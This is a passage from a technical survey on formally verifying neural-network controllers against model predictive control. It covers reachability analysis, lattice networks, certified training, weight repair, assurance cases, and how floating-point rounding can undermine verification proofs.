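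Solve times for both methods grew roughly exponentially with the number of neurons. Computing the worst-case error was faster than checking stability for small networks but slower for larger ones, even though it is the simpler kind of program. Adding states does not by itself add binary variables, but lengthening the horizon does, because it adds constraints to the MPC problem.

Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, avoid binary variables altogether. They describe the neurons and the MPC law by quadratic inequalities, and solve a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices, to find numbers a and b with

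|u_NN(x) − u_MPC(x)|² ≤ a‖x‖² + b.

The method gives an upper bound rather than the exact maximum, but it also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. If both controllers output zero at the origin, b can be zero, and the bound then shrinks with the state, as convergence to the origin requires. The MPC law in this setting has limits on its inputs but none on its states.

### Reachable sets and Lyapunov functions

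Some safety specifications don't involve a target controller. Given a set of initial states, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach after K steps. Sosnin and Tsay encode the system and K copies of the network, one per step, and then maximise the final state in several directions. Each maximum gives one flat side of a set that encloses all the final states. If the enclosing set at each step contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe for those K steps.

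This alone proves nothing about step K + 1. But if the set after K steps lies inside the initial set, the same argument applies again from there, so the guarantee extends to all time. The hand check is an example with K = 1, since [−3.78, 3.825] lies inside [−4, 4]. The number of binary variables is K times the number of neurons, so long horizons quickly become hard to compute, and errors in the limits on each neuron accumulate from one step to the next.

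A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. The MPC cost V above is an example. Finding such a function proves that the state settles at the resting point, and the proof isn't limited to a fixed number of steps. The set of states where the function is below a given constant is invariant as long as the function decreases throughout that set.

Choosing the function is the hard part. For the network from the hand check, the distance from the origin does not work, because it fails to shrink when the state is between about −0.11 and 0.0125. The distance from the true resting point works on all of [−4, 4]. Some methods learn a candidate function and use a verifier to find states where it fails, but Schwan and colleagues note that such loops may never finish. Other methods use the verifier while training the controller, as the next section describes.

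### Unsafe, not proved and timed out

A check can end without a proof for different reasons. If the checker returns an actual run that breaks the specification, the controller is unsafe. For the faulty three-neuron network, that run is the single step from 4 to 4.8. Anyone can confirm the violation by simulation, and a more powerful solver would not change the result.

"Not proved" means that the method finished but its condition failed. The condition may be stricter than safety requires, as for systems c and f, or the method may have overestimated the range of the network's outputs. For example, interval arithmetic cannot prove that [−4, 4] is invariant for the hand-checked network, although it is. A network that exceeds an error tolerance also counts as "not proved". The solver may return a state where the network differs too much from its target, but this doesn't show that the network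 is unsafe. The one-neuron controller in the first section is far from its target and still safe.

If the solver times out before finishing the search, its best upper bound so far is still valid and may be useful. However, the absence of a counterexample is not evidence of safety, since the solver may not have reached a branch that contains one.

### How hard the check can get

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, where checking means deciding whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within another set of linear limits, such as an unsafe range. A linear program can quickly check any one on/off pattern of the neurons, but a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ patterns. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the problem is NP-complete even with one hidden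 layer.

As with training, worst-case results do not describe typical problems. For example, the solver found the exact worst-case error of the power converter's network, which has 100 neurons in its hidden layers. Two annual competitions track what the tools can do. In VNN-COMP, tools check networks on their own against limits on inputs and outputs. A tool loses far more points for a wrong answer than it gains for a right one, so reporting "unknown" is better than guessing. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds like those above with branch and bound, won every year from 2021 to 2025.

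Many of the VNN-COMP networks are image classifiers far larger than the controllers in this section. Verifying them typically means checking tiny changes to one image, under which most neurons stay on or stay off. Proving a controller safe usually means covering a wide range of states, over which many neurons switch, so the size of these classifiers is not a reliable guide to how large a controller can be verified.

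ARCH-COMP has a category for neural networks in a closed loop. Its benchmarks include a quadrotor with nonlinear dynamics and 12 states, more than any of the systems above. The quadrotor's specification covers five seconds of flight, so successful verification gives a guarantee only for that time.

### Lattice networks are easier to check

The hardness proofs use networks with many inputs, roughly one for each true-or-false variable in a logical formula. A controller has only one input for each of the system's state variables. If the number of state variables is fixed, the time to check a two-level lattice network grows polynomially with the network's size.

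The network from the hand check has the lattice form u = max{min(1.02, 0.0225 − 1.995x), −0.975}. Adding 1.2x to each piece gives the next state, which is again a lattice function:

x⁺ = max{min(1.2x + 1.02, 0.0225 − 0.795x), 1.2x − 0.975}.

The controller's output exceeds 4 only if all the pieces in some subset exceed 4 at once. One small linear program per subset checks this by finding the largest value that the smallest piece reaches over [−4, 4]. That value is 0.42 for the first subset and 3.825 for the second, so the upper limit holds.

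The lower limit takes more work to check, because x⁺ falls below −4 only if every subset contains a piece below −4, and that piece may differ between subsets. The check splits the range wherever a piece equals −4, so that each piece stays above or below −4 on either side of a split. The only such point in the range is x ≈ −2.52, where 1.2x − 0.975 = −4. To the left, only the last piece is below −4. Both pieces in the first subset are above −4, so x⁺ is too. To the right, all three pieces are above −4, so the lower limit holds across the range.

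In general, N pieces give N such boundaries. The number of regions between them grows like Nⁿ/n! for n states, by the formula used earlier to count orderings. This limit does not apply to an ordinary deep network, because each added layer can multiply the number of regions.

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) proves that, for a linear system with a fixed number of state variables, the exact set of states reachable in one step can be computed in polynomial time. The *Fast BATLLNN* paper reports that a verifier built on the lattice structure was more than 400 times faster than the best general tool on a set of artificial lattice networks.

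Polynomial growth can still be too fast. For a linear system with two states and a lattice controller with 400 pieces, each limit on the next state requires about 80,000 regions. With four states and 1,638 pieces, the size of Karg and Lucia's pendulum law, each limit requires up to about 3 × 10¹¹ regions. The method also no longer applies if training changes the weights that compute the maximums and minimums, because the result is then an ordinary ReLU network.

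An architecture can therefore also help after training, by making the trained weights easier to check. This benefit comes from the lattice form, not from the guarantee that suitable weights exist. A lattice network too small to represent the target is just as easy to check, and it is just as safe to use if it passes.

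## Ways to narrow the gap between architecture and trained weights

When a trained network fails a check, training it again with more data may not help. The engineer can also compute the weights without training, design the network so that a property holds for every choice of weights, use the verifier during training, or alter the weights afterwards.

### Computing the weights

Training normally uses one control input per sampled state, but solving the MPC problem at that state also gives the affine formula for the control input throughout the surrounding region. In *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression*, Xu, Lou and colleagues (2021) record this formula at every sample and build a lattice controller from these formulas.

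At each sample, the method collects all the recorded formulas whose value there is at least the control input, and takes their minimum. The controller's output is the largest of these minimums. In the running example, the samples −2, 0 and 2 supply the formulas 1, −2x and −1. The group is {1, −2x} at the first two samples and {1, −1} at the third, so the controller is max{min(1, −2x), −1}, which is the target. Gradient descent can get stuck with formulas assigned to the wrong minimums, but here the assignment follows from comparing the three formulas' values with the control input at each sample.

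Too few samples can give a wrong controller. With samples only at −2 and 2, the formulas are 1 and −1, and the resulting controller always outputs 1. Xu and colleagues detect this by checking that each group's minimum does not exceed the control input at any of the other samples. If it does, continuity implies that the law has another piece between the two samples, so they repeatedly halve the line segment between them and sample at the midpoints. Here the first midpoint is 0, which supplies the missing formula, −2x. Once every pair of samples passes the check, the controller equals the MPC law at each sample and throughout the unique-order region around it.

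For all other states, they build a mirrored controller, which takes the minimum of several maximums. In the example it is min{1, max(−2x, −1)}. If the samples cover every distinct formula in the law, the original controller never exceeds the law and the mirrored one never falls below it, so both equal the law wherever they agree.

The two controllers can agree even when the samples have missed a formula. If the law to be copied had the same steep extra piece between 3.96 and 4 as the faulty three-neuron network, the samples −2, 0 and 2 would still give the same two controllers as before, which agree at every state but would both be wrong at x = 4. Xu and colleagues also use linear programs to look for signs of missing formulas over the whole region, but this example would pass that test too.

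They tried the method on Karg and Lucia's pendulum on a cart, using 4,096 samples on a grid with eight points per side. In the region they chose, the law has only 13 distinct formulas, and the controller needs six minimums. The whole computation took 41 seconds. The controller stores 143 numbers, compared with 104,535 for the explicit law. The controller is smaller than AReN's architecture because AReN has to allow for every possible ordering of the pieces, whereas this method uses only the orderings it finds. The choice of region also helps, since a larger region has 47 distinct formulas.

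The original and mirrored controllers agreed with each other and with the MPC law at five million random states. By Hoeffding's inequality, they are exact on at least 99.9% of the region, with 99.99% confidence. This is still a statistical claim, but a lattice controller is a ReLU network, so the mixed-integer program from the previous section could compare it with the MPC law at every state. That would give a trained-network guarantee, even though the weights were not trained, without assuming that the samples found every formula.

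For a ten-state system, a grid with eight points per side would need about a billion samples. Xu and colleagues instead took 7,802 samples along 300 simulated runs of the MPC controller and obtained 16 distinct formulas in 85 seconds. Doubling the horizon to 20 steps raised the time to 229 seconds. However, the runs visit only some of the states, so the samples can miss pieces that apply elsewhere. In the journal version, Xu, Lou and colleagues (2025) draw the samples from a set that the controller can keep invariant. *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) applies the idea to satellites and keeps only the formulas of the most important regions, so the result is not exact.

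### Limits that hold for every choice of weights

Clipping the output to [−1, 1] enforces the input limit for every choice of weights, but the state still escapes if training leaves both neurons inactive and the output at 0.

Clipping can guarantee invariance if its limits depend on the state. The next state is 1.2x + u, so it lies in [−4, 4] when u is between −4 − 1.2x and 4 − 1.2x. Together with the input limits, this requires

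max(−1, −4 − 1.2x) ≤ u ≤ min(1, 4 − 1.2x).

At x = 4, the permitted inputs run from −1 to −0.8, and no state in [−4, 4] has a narrower range. Clipping the network's output to the permitted range at each state therefore keeps [−4, 4] invariant for every choice of weights. With the inactive network, the state still grows from 1 to 3.58. Clipping then changes the input from 0 to −0.30, so the state moves to 4 instead of 4.30 and stays at 4. The guarantee for all weights thus covers invariance but not convergence to the origin.

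Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this idea to several outputs. Let f(x) be the output of an ordinary network, and let the constraints be l(x) ≤ A(x)u ≤ h(x). A final layer computes

u = f + A⁺[ReLU(l − Af) − ReLU(Af − h)],

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. The layer moves each violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the value of every satisfied one unchanged. Gradients can pass through it, so the network can learn with the layer in place.

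The formula works if, at every state, some output satisfies all the constraints and the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can have no more rows than the controller has outputs. The running example has one control input, so its two pairs of limits combine into a single interval. With several control inputs, limits on each one already use all the available rows. Adding a safety constraint that combines the inputs then requires a different version of HardNet, which solves a convex optimisation problem each time the controller runs.

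Min and Azizan also prove that if ordinary networks can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function, networks with the layer can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function that satisfies the constraints. HardNet therefore has an all-weights guarantee that the constraints hold and an existence guarantee that some network approximates the target well. Neither ensures that training will find such a network.

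In one experiment, a wheeled robot had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. For each obstacle, Min and Azizan used a control barrier function h, which is non-negative only at safe states. The constraint is that h must not fall faster than αh, for a chosen α > 0. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the robot cannot cross the boundary. The table compares four of the controllers:

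| Controller | Average cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 421.9 | 157.6 |
| Network trained with a penalty for violations | 480.1 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 518.9 | 0 |
| Existing controller, corrected at each step | 948.3 | 0 |

HardNet's cost is 23% higher than the ordinary network's, but the ordinary network violates the constraints badly. The corrected controller is also safe but has a much higher cost, because it stays as close as possible to a controller designed without accounting for obstacles. HardNet's safety depends on an accurate model of the robot. The barrier argument also requires the constraint to hold continuously, while a digital controller updates its output only at intervals.

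*A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data*, by Maddalena, Moraes and colleagues (2020), shows how an existence guarantee and an all-weights guarantee can leave the result of training open. Their network contains a small quadratic program between two linear layers, and a final layer keeps the control inputs within their limits for every choice of weights. They also state a theorem that some choice of weights reproduces any MPC law with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. (The published proof inverts a matrix with one row per constraint and one column per planned input, so it doesn't work when every input has both an upper and a lower limit.)

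In one experiment, the network was trained to imitate an MPC law with 2,337 regions for a power converter. Ten networks were trained for each of seven sizes of quadratic program, all much smaller than the theorem requires. Larger networks did not always reach a lower loss, partly because the result depended on the starting weights. Only the best networks of the two largest sizes met the specification for the converter's steady-state error. These controllers needed at most 34 kB of memory, compared with 518 kB for the explicit MPC law.

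### Stability for every choice of weights

A network can also be part of a controller that is stable whatever its weights are. Suppose the running example has no input limits but has an unknown disturbance d, so that x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d. Let the controller be u = −x + q, where q comes from a network. The controller predicts the next state as 1.2x + u, and the network receives only the difference between the measured state and this prediction. That difference is the disturbance d, which does not depend on q. The closed loop is

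x⁺ = 0.2x + q + d.

The network's output affects the state but not the network's own later inputs, so the network cannot create an unstable feedback loop. If its output fades once the disturbances stop, the state settles at the origin.

This is a simple case of the Youla parameterisation. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) explains that, for linear systems, this parameterisation describes every linear controller that stabilises the system. Older nonlinear versions saw little practical use, and some were hard to optimise because they required inverting an operator.

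The network must itself be stable for every choice of weights. *Youla-REN* (2021) uses a recurrent equilibrium network, which combines a linear system with memory and a layer of neurons. The neurons' outputs feed back into their inputs, so the controller has to solve an equation to find the outputs. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) compares this layer to a network with infinitely many identical layers. In *React to Surprises* (2025), a smooth formula turns any list of real numbers into a stable network of this kind, and the Youla construction turns that network into a stabilising controller. Ordinary gradient descent can then search without constraints, because every list gives a stable closed loop.

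Input limits can break this guarantee because a stable network's output fades over time but may still be too large for the actuator. Suppose the running example starts at x = 4 and the network outputs q = 5 for one step and 0 afterwards. The first input is −4 + 5 = 1, so the state moves to 5.8. Without limits, the next input is −5.8 and the state returns to 1.16. With the limits, the strongest correction is −1, so the state moves to 5.96 and keeps growing.

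### Training on counterexamples

The simplest way to use a verifier in training is to train a network, check it, add any unsafe states the verifier finds to the data and train again. If the verifier later proves that the network meets the specification, that network has a trained-network guarantee. But the loop may never reach that point, because each round corrects the network only at particular states, and new errors can appear between them.

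The loop must end if every round of training keeps the network's slope within a fixed limit and matches the target exactly at all the counterexamples found so far. Suppose the network in the running example again has a slope of at most 3, so that its error changes by at most 5 per unit of x. The error is zero at the earlier counterexamples and must be above 0.2 at a new one, so the new one must be more than 0.04 away from all of them. The range [−4, 4] has room for at most 200 such points, so the loop ends after at most 200 counterexamples. However, gradient descent may fail to find an exact fit within the slope limit, and the maximum number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

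In *A Framework for the Competitive Analysis of Model Predictive Controllers*, Bellis, Denil and colleagues (2023) use such a loop to check performance. They train a network to imitate an MPC controller, then check whether the network's cost can exceed that of any alternative controller in a given class by more than a chosen amount. If the checking tool, Verisig, finds a run with too high a cost, they test whether the MPC controller would behave the same way. If it would not, they add data from that run and retrain the network. A successful check applies to the network but not to the MPC controller it imitates.

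Bellis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer this question in every case for the general class of systems they consider. Their tool can return "unknown", and a person then has to change the model or the tool's settings. If retraining keeps failing, they suggest adding layers, which they say is often enough, citing the universal approximation theorem. But that theorem only guarantees that a suitable network exists, so training the larger network may still fail.

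### Training on bounds

A network can be correct at every tested state and still be hard to verify, because the verifier works with bounds over whole regions. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes these bounds in the training loss.

For example, interval arithmetic on the faulty three-neuron network gives an upper bound of 5 on the next state over the interval [3.9, 4]. Because this exceeds 4, the loss is positive even if no sample lies in the faulty interval. The bound falls as the third neuron's output weight falls, so gradient descent reduces the fault. Without the third neuron, the bound on the same interval is exactly 4, although the true maximum is 3.8. Splitting the interval in half lowers the bound for [3.95, 4] to 3.9, which leaves a margin of 0.1.

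Shi and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. For every state x in a chosen box with V(x) < ρ, they require

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with x⁺ also in the box,

where κ is a positive constant. If this holds, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ converges to the resting point. A network could satisfy the condition trivially by making V large almost everywhere, so the loss also rewards a large certified region. The method divides the box into smaller boxes and computes a bound on the violation in each. After every pass through the data, it splits the boxes that it cannot yet verify. It also searches for the worst individual states, which removes most real violations early on.

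Their largest test was a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Verification took 49 seconds, down from 1.1 hours with the best earlier method, which trained on counterexamples, and the certified region was 16 times as large. When the controller had to estimate the state from incomplete measurements, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the certified region was 164 times as large.

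Training can end with some boxes unverified, so Shi and colleagues run α,β-CROWN on the finished network. If this final check succeeds, it gives a trained-network guarantee for the certified region. The method doesn't guarantee that any particular training run will pass.

### Restricting training to safe controllers

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) do most of the safety analysis before training. They divide the state space into boxes and the possible affine control laws into sets. For each box and each set of laws, they compute an overestimate of the states the system could reach in one step. Working backwards from the obstacles, they discard a box if every set of laws might lead from it to an obstacle or to a box already discarded. Every remaining box has at least one set of laws that keeps the system within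 the remaining boxes.

In the running example, the laws u = kx + b with k between −0.1 and 0 and b between −1 and −0.8 are safe on [3.5, 4] because none of them can send the state above 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 or near the lower limit.

They then train a small network for each box. A linear program adjusts the output weights so that every affine piece in the box belongs to the chosen safe set, while limiting how much the output changes. Safety therefore does not depend on how well training went. This is close to an all-weights guarantee, but it applies only after the adjustment and only if the linear program has a solution. If all the hidden neurons are inactive in part of a box, the output there is constant whatever the output weights are, so the adjustment fails unless the safe set contains a constant law.

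The guarantee covers avoiding obstacles but not reaching a goal, which still depends on training. Sun and Shoukry give a condition that an engineer can check separately for each box. If a network fails it, the engineer can retrain that network without affecting the others.

They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with three states, using 552 boxes in one workspace and 904 in another. Each local network had four hidden neurons. In all the runs they show, the robot avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal. Ordinary imitation learning on the same data, using networks with up to three layers of 128 neurons, produced controllers that steered the robot into obstacles from some starting states. The combined controller switches between the local networks with step functions, so its output can jump at the edge of a box, unlike the output of a ReLU network.

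The analysis takes much more computation as the number of states grows. For a simple linear system, going from two states to ten raised the number of boxes from 69 to 17,664 and the time to build the graph of possible transitions from under a second to 2.7 hours. The number of boxes only doubled with each added state, which suggests a very coarse grid. A controller that needed finer boxes would become impractical to analyze with far fewer states.

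### Repairing a trained network

Retraining to fix one unsafe state can make other states unsafe. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, note that repeated training and checking can alternate between two safety properties, restoring one and losing the other each time. They propose changing the weights of a trained lattice network directly.

The repair starts with a controller that is safe for a given number of steps from a known set of states, but whose next step is unsafe from one state outside that set. The repair must make that step safe and preserve the original guarantee. It leaves the architecture and routing unchanged and changes the coefficients of the affine pieces as little as possible.

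The lattice form makes this easier because each piece has its own coefficients, whereas one weight in an ordinary deep network can affect many pieces. Suppose training in the running example produced

u = max{min(1, −2x), −0.7}.

This controller keeps [−3.5, 3.5] invariant but sends 4 to 4.1. The active piece at x = 4 is the constant −0.7, and its value there must fall to −0.8 or below. The smallest change to its coefficients, measured as the sum of the changes in slope and constant, replaces −0.7 with −0.025x − 0.7, which keeps the state 4 at 4. Checking the ends of each piece, as in the previous section, shows that all of [−4, 4] is now invariant. But the repair leaves no margin, so a small disturbance at x = 4 could still push the state out.

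Repairing the active piece can fail if another piece then becomes active. For example, if the maximum also contained a piece equal to −0.75, that piece would become active at x = 4 after the repair and send the state to 4.05. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore solve a local problem, which changes the faulty piece so that the next state is safe, and a global problem, which ensures that this piece determines the output at the state being repaired. Both must also keep the system safe when it starts in the original set, because a piece may be active far from the state that prompted the repair.

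Santa Cruz and colleagues replace these requirements with stricter conditions that they can solve as two convex optimisation problems. If the solver finds a solution, the repaired network has a trained-network guarantee for the original set and for one step from the repaired state. If it finds none, a repair may still exist, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. The method keeps the routing fixed, so it can't correct a wrong routing. Any other unsafe states need their own repairs, and a guarantee beyond one step from the repaired state needs a new check. They tested the method on a simple model of a four-wheel car.

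### How the methods compare

The table covers five of the methods. The performance figures are not directly comparable, because each paper measures something different.

| Method | Main assumptions | Scale reached | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight construction (Xu and colleagues) | Linear MPC; samples find every formula | 10 states, horizon of 20 steps | No difference from the MPC law found in random tests |
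| Projection layer (Min and Azizan) | Known model; constraints always satisfiable | Wheeled robot, two obstacles | Cost 23% above an ordinary network that violates the constraints |
| Certified training (Shi and colleagues) | Known model; final check succeeds | Quadrotor moving in a plane | Certified region 16 to 164 times larger than before; control cost not compared |
| Safe sets of control laws (Sun and Shoukry) | Known model; weight adjustment has a solution | Robot with 3 states; analysis alone with 10 | Adjustment usually changed the weights little |
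| Repair (Santa Cruz and colleagues) | Known model; lattice network; convex conditions have a solution | Simple four-wheel car model | Minimises the change in weights, not the control cost |

Every method in the table needs a model of the system, but none requires proving before training that the network is large enough. Xu and colleagues find the number of pieces from their samples. Min and Azizan used 200 neurons per hidden layer, and Sun and Shoukry used four per box. If a network is too small, certified training fails its final check and a repair may have no solution. A projection layer still enforces its constraints, but the controller may perform poorly.

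## What an assurance case for a learned controller must show

A trained-network guarantee is a proof about two formulas, one for the network and one for the system it controls. To show that the real machine is safe, both formulas must describe it well enough and the proof must cover the right property. Engineers set out this wider reasoning in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim concerns safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

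### The chain of claims

For a neural controller, the argument needs most or all of these claims:

- The specification is adequate, so a system that meets it is safe.
- The architecture is sufficient, so some choice of weights meets the specification.
- The trained weights are correct.
- The implementation is faithful, so the chip computes the function that the proof describes.
- The plant model is valid ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the system under control).
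- The system operates inside the domain that the proof covers.

An existence guarantee supports only the claim about the architecture. A trained-network guarantee supports the claim about the weights, and therefore the claim about the architecture too. An all-weights guarantee also supports both claims for the property it covers. None of these guarantees supports the other four claims.

An existence guarantee shows that some choice of weights reproduces the target, so it cannot establish that a controller's trained weights keep the state in range. Two hidden neurons can reproduce the target exactly, but the all-zero network also has two hidden neurons, and it sends the state from 4 to 4.8, which is out of range. A low training loss is not enough either, since the faulty three-neuron network can fit every sample exactly and still fail at state 4.

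The table gives the argument for the hand-checked network after its constant was lowered to 0.9975:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping x in [−4, 4] and u in [−1, 1] is safe | Hazard analysis of the physical system | The analysis may have missed a hazard |
| Two hidden neurons are enough | Exact weights written out by hand | None, but other weights may be unsafe |
| The trained weights keep [−4, 4] invariant | Four evaluations, with next states between −3.8025 and 3.8025 | A mistake in the check |
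| The chip computes this function | A bound on the rounding error, under 0.00001 in single precision | A compiler or software update may change the calculation |
| The system follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u | Measurements of the real system | Wear, or disturbances that the model leaves out |
| The state starts in [−4, 4] | A check at start-up | A faulty sensor |

The evaluations leave a margin of 0.1975 between the largest next state and the edge of the range. Errors in the model and in the implementation both reduce this margin. If the true growth factor is 1.23 instead of 1.2, the state 4 moves to 3.92, which is still safe. If the actuator delivers only 90% of the commanded input, 4 moves to 3.90, which is also safe. With both faults together, 4 moves to 4.02 and keeps growing. Testing each fault separately would miss this failure, so the case must show that the combined effect of all the errors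 fits within the margin.

Specifications need their own evidence because someone has to translate a safety goal into something a verifier can check. Hawkins and colleagues describe a driving system that must correctly locate pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. For the network, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. A network could meet that requirement and still be unsafe if 10% is too generous. AMLAS takes the system-level safety requirements as given, an explicit assumption that the safety case for the whole system must justify.

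Defining the domain can also take considerable work. Aviation engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a component must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) develops a procedure for writing one and applies it to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use.

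### After retraining or compression

Evidence about trained weights applies only to the exact weights checked. Retraining and fine-tuning both change the weights, so the trained-network guarantee no longer applies afterward. They usually leave the architecture unchanged, in which case the existence guarantee still holds.

Even a small change can make the controller unsafe. The checked network in the table is

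u = 0.9975 − 1.05·ReLU(1.9x + 0.95) + 1.05·ReLU(1.9x − 0.95).

If fine-tuning changes only the first output weight, from −1.05 to −1, the input at x = 4 weakens from −0.9975 to −0.57 and the state moves to 4.23. The two ReLU terms nearly cancel at large x, so a 5% change in one changes their difference by a much larger percentage.

An engineer can reuse the earlier result if the new network's output provably differs from the old one's by at most 0.1975 at every state in [−4, 4], because the new network then also keeps that range invariant. Proving this bound still requires checking the new weights, which the mixed-integer method described earlier can do. A projection layer's all-weights guarantee needs no new check after retraining if the layer and the model behind it stay the same.

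Compression can affect both kinds of guarantee. Pruning removes neurons, which changes the architecture. If it removes either of the two neurons here, no choice of the remaining weights can reproduce the target. Quantisation keeps the neurons but stores each weight with fewer digits. The existence proof may rely on weights that the coarser format cannot represent, so it also needs to be rechecked after quantisation.

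The running example shows how much the details of quantisation can matter. Rounding all seven numbers in the checked network to the nearest whole number gives

u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1),

which is exactly the target. Cutting off the digits after the decimal point instead gives −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x), which is zero at every state. Both versions have the same architecture and come from the same certified network, but one matches the target and the other lets the state escape. The engineer therefore has to verify the weights after compression, in the form in which the chip will use them.

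### From real-number proofs to deployed arithmetic

Most proofs about networks treat every number as a real number with unlimited digits. Processors usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision (32 bits), 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first.

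*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's result. Jia and Rinard tested image classifiers with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming that tries to prove that no change to a given image within a small limit per pixel alters the classifier's label. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just certified it. They then took the permitted variation that came closest to changing the label and added random changes, initially up to 0.0000002 per pixel.

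In a test on 64 images with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, 82 of the 320 cases yielded a permitted image that the running network labelled differently, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These failures came from images with almost no margin. A controller with a comfortable margin, like the one in the table, can tolerate ordinary rounding errors. The repaired controller in the previous section cannot, because it keeps a state of 4 at exactly 4. If rounding pushes the next state above 4 by one ten-millionth, each later step multiplies the excess by 1.175, and the state reaches 4.1 after about 86 steps.

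Rounding can also have large effects when someone designs the network to exploit it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave a handwritten-digit classifier a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The neuron's output depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and they used it to trigger a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit precision and 0.11% in 32-bit. They tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, and each missed a backdoor that responded to a precision other than the verifier's own.

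Other versions of the backdoor responded to the order in which numbers were added. With the same software library on a GPU, one network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten. All the verifiers detected this backdoor but missed another that far fewer orderings activate. None of the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried activated this second backdoor, though other environments might.

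The same trick works on a controller. Suppose the constant in the checked network is computed as 2²⁴ + 0.9975 − 2²⁴. The proof of invariance still holds because the constant's value is unchanged in real arithmetic, but in single precision it becomes 0. At x = −4 both ReLU terms are zero, so the controller outputs 0 and the state moves to −4.8. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pattern, but an engineer who receives weights from an untrusted supplier can't assume it is absent.

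Several remedies exist:

- The verifier can round every bound outwards, so that its range includes the effects of rounding. This covers only the implementation it models, and a faster convolution method or a different chip may need a new analysis.
- The engineer can fix the precision, the rounding rule and the order of operations on the deployed chip. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then reliable if the verifier follows the same order and rules. A small controller on a single processor core can probably meet this condition more easily than a large network on a GPU.
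- A solver can use exact fractions. Jia and Rinard point out that the network would then have to run in exact arithmetic too, which common deep-learning libraries do not support.
- The network can use quantised or fixed-point arithmetic. If all correct results are multiples of a known step and the computing error is less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct result.

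Jia and Rinard reject arbitrary safety margins, such as verifying for pixel changes up to 0.1 and claiming safety up to 0.09999. The table's bound of 0.00001 is instead calculated by adding up the largest possible rounding error of each stored number and each operation. For the version with 2²⁴, the same calculation would give a bound of about 1, which would reveal the problem.

### What current guidance asks for

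AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, has six stages, each of which produces its own argument: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Evidence for the choice of architecture fits in model learning, because that stage covers creating and testing the model. A proof about the finished weights belongs in model verification, and evidence about the chip's arithmetic belongs in model deployment. If verification fails, the engineer may have to return to training, the data or the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses AMLAS to build a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and reports that the process requires 34 pieces of safety evidence.

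Europe's main aviation guidance is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA offers it as a first set of usable objectives, not yet as definitive guidance. Its central idea is "learning assurance", meaning planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs adequately on new inputs.

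EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out the development process as a W-shaped diagram. Management of the learning process, model training and verification of the learning process are separate steps, followed by implementation and a further verification of the "inference model", the version that runs on the aircraft. Because the steps are separate, good evidence at one can't replace missing evidence at another.

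According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software and to concentrate on the fixed model that will be deployed. An applicant who wants to claim that training reliably produces a safe model must also qualify the training tools (EASA objective LM-03). The applicant must provide evidence that any conversion between training and deployment does not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06). If the hardware or software platform changes, the applicant must work out which objectives need new evidence, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

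EASA also asks for measurable bounds on how well the model generalises (LM-04). A bound on the average error over new samples would not rule out the narrow fault near x = 4, but a bound on the largest error could.

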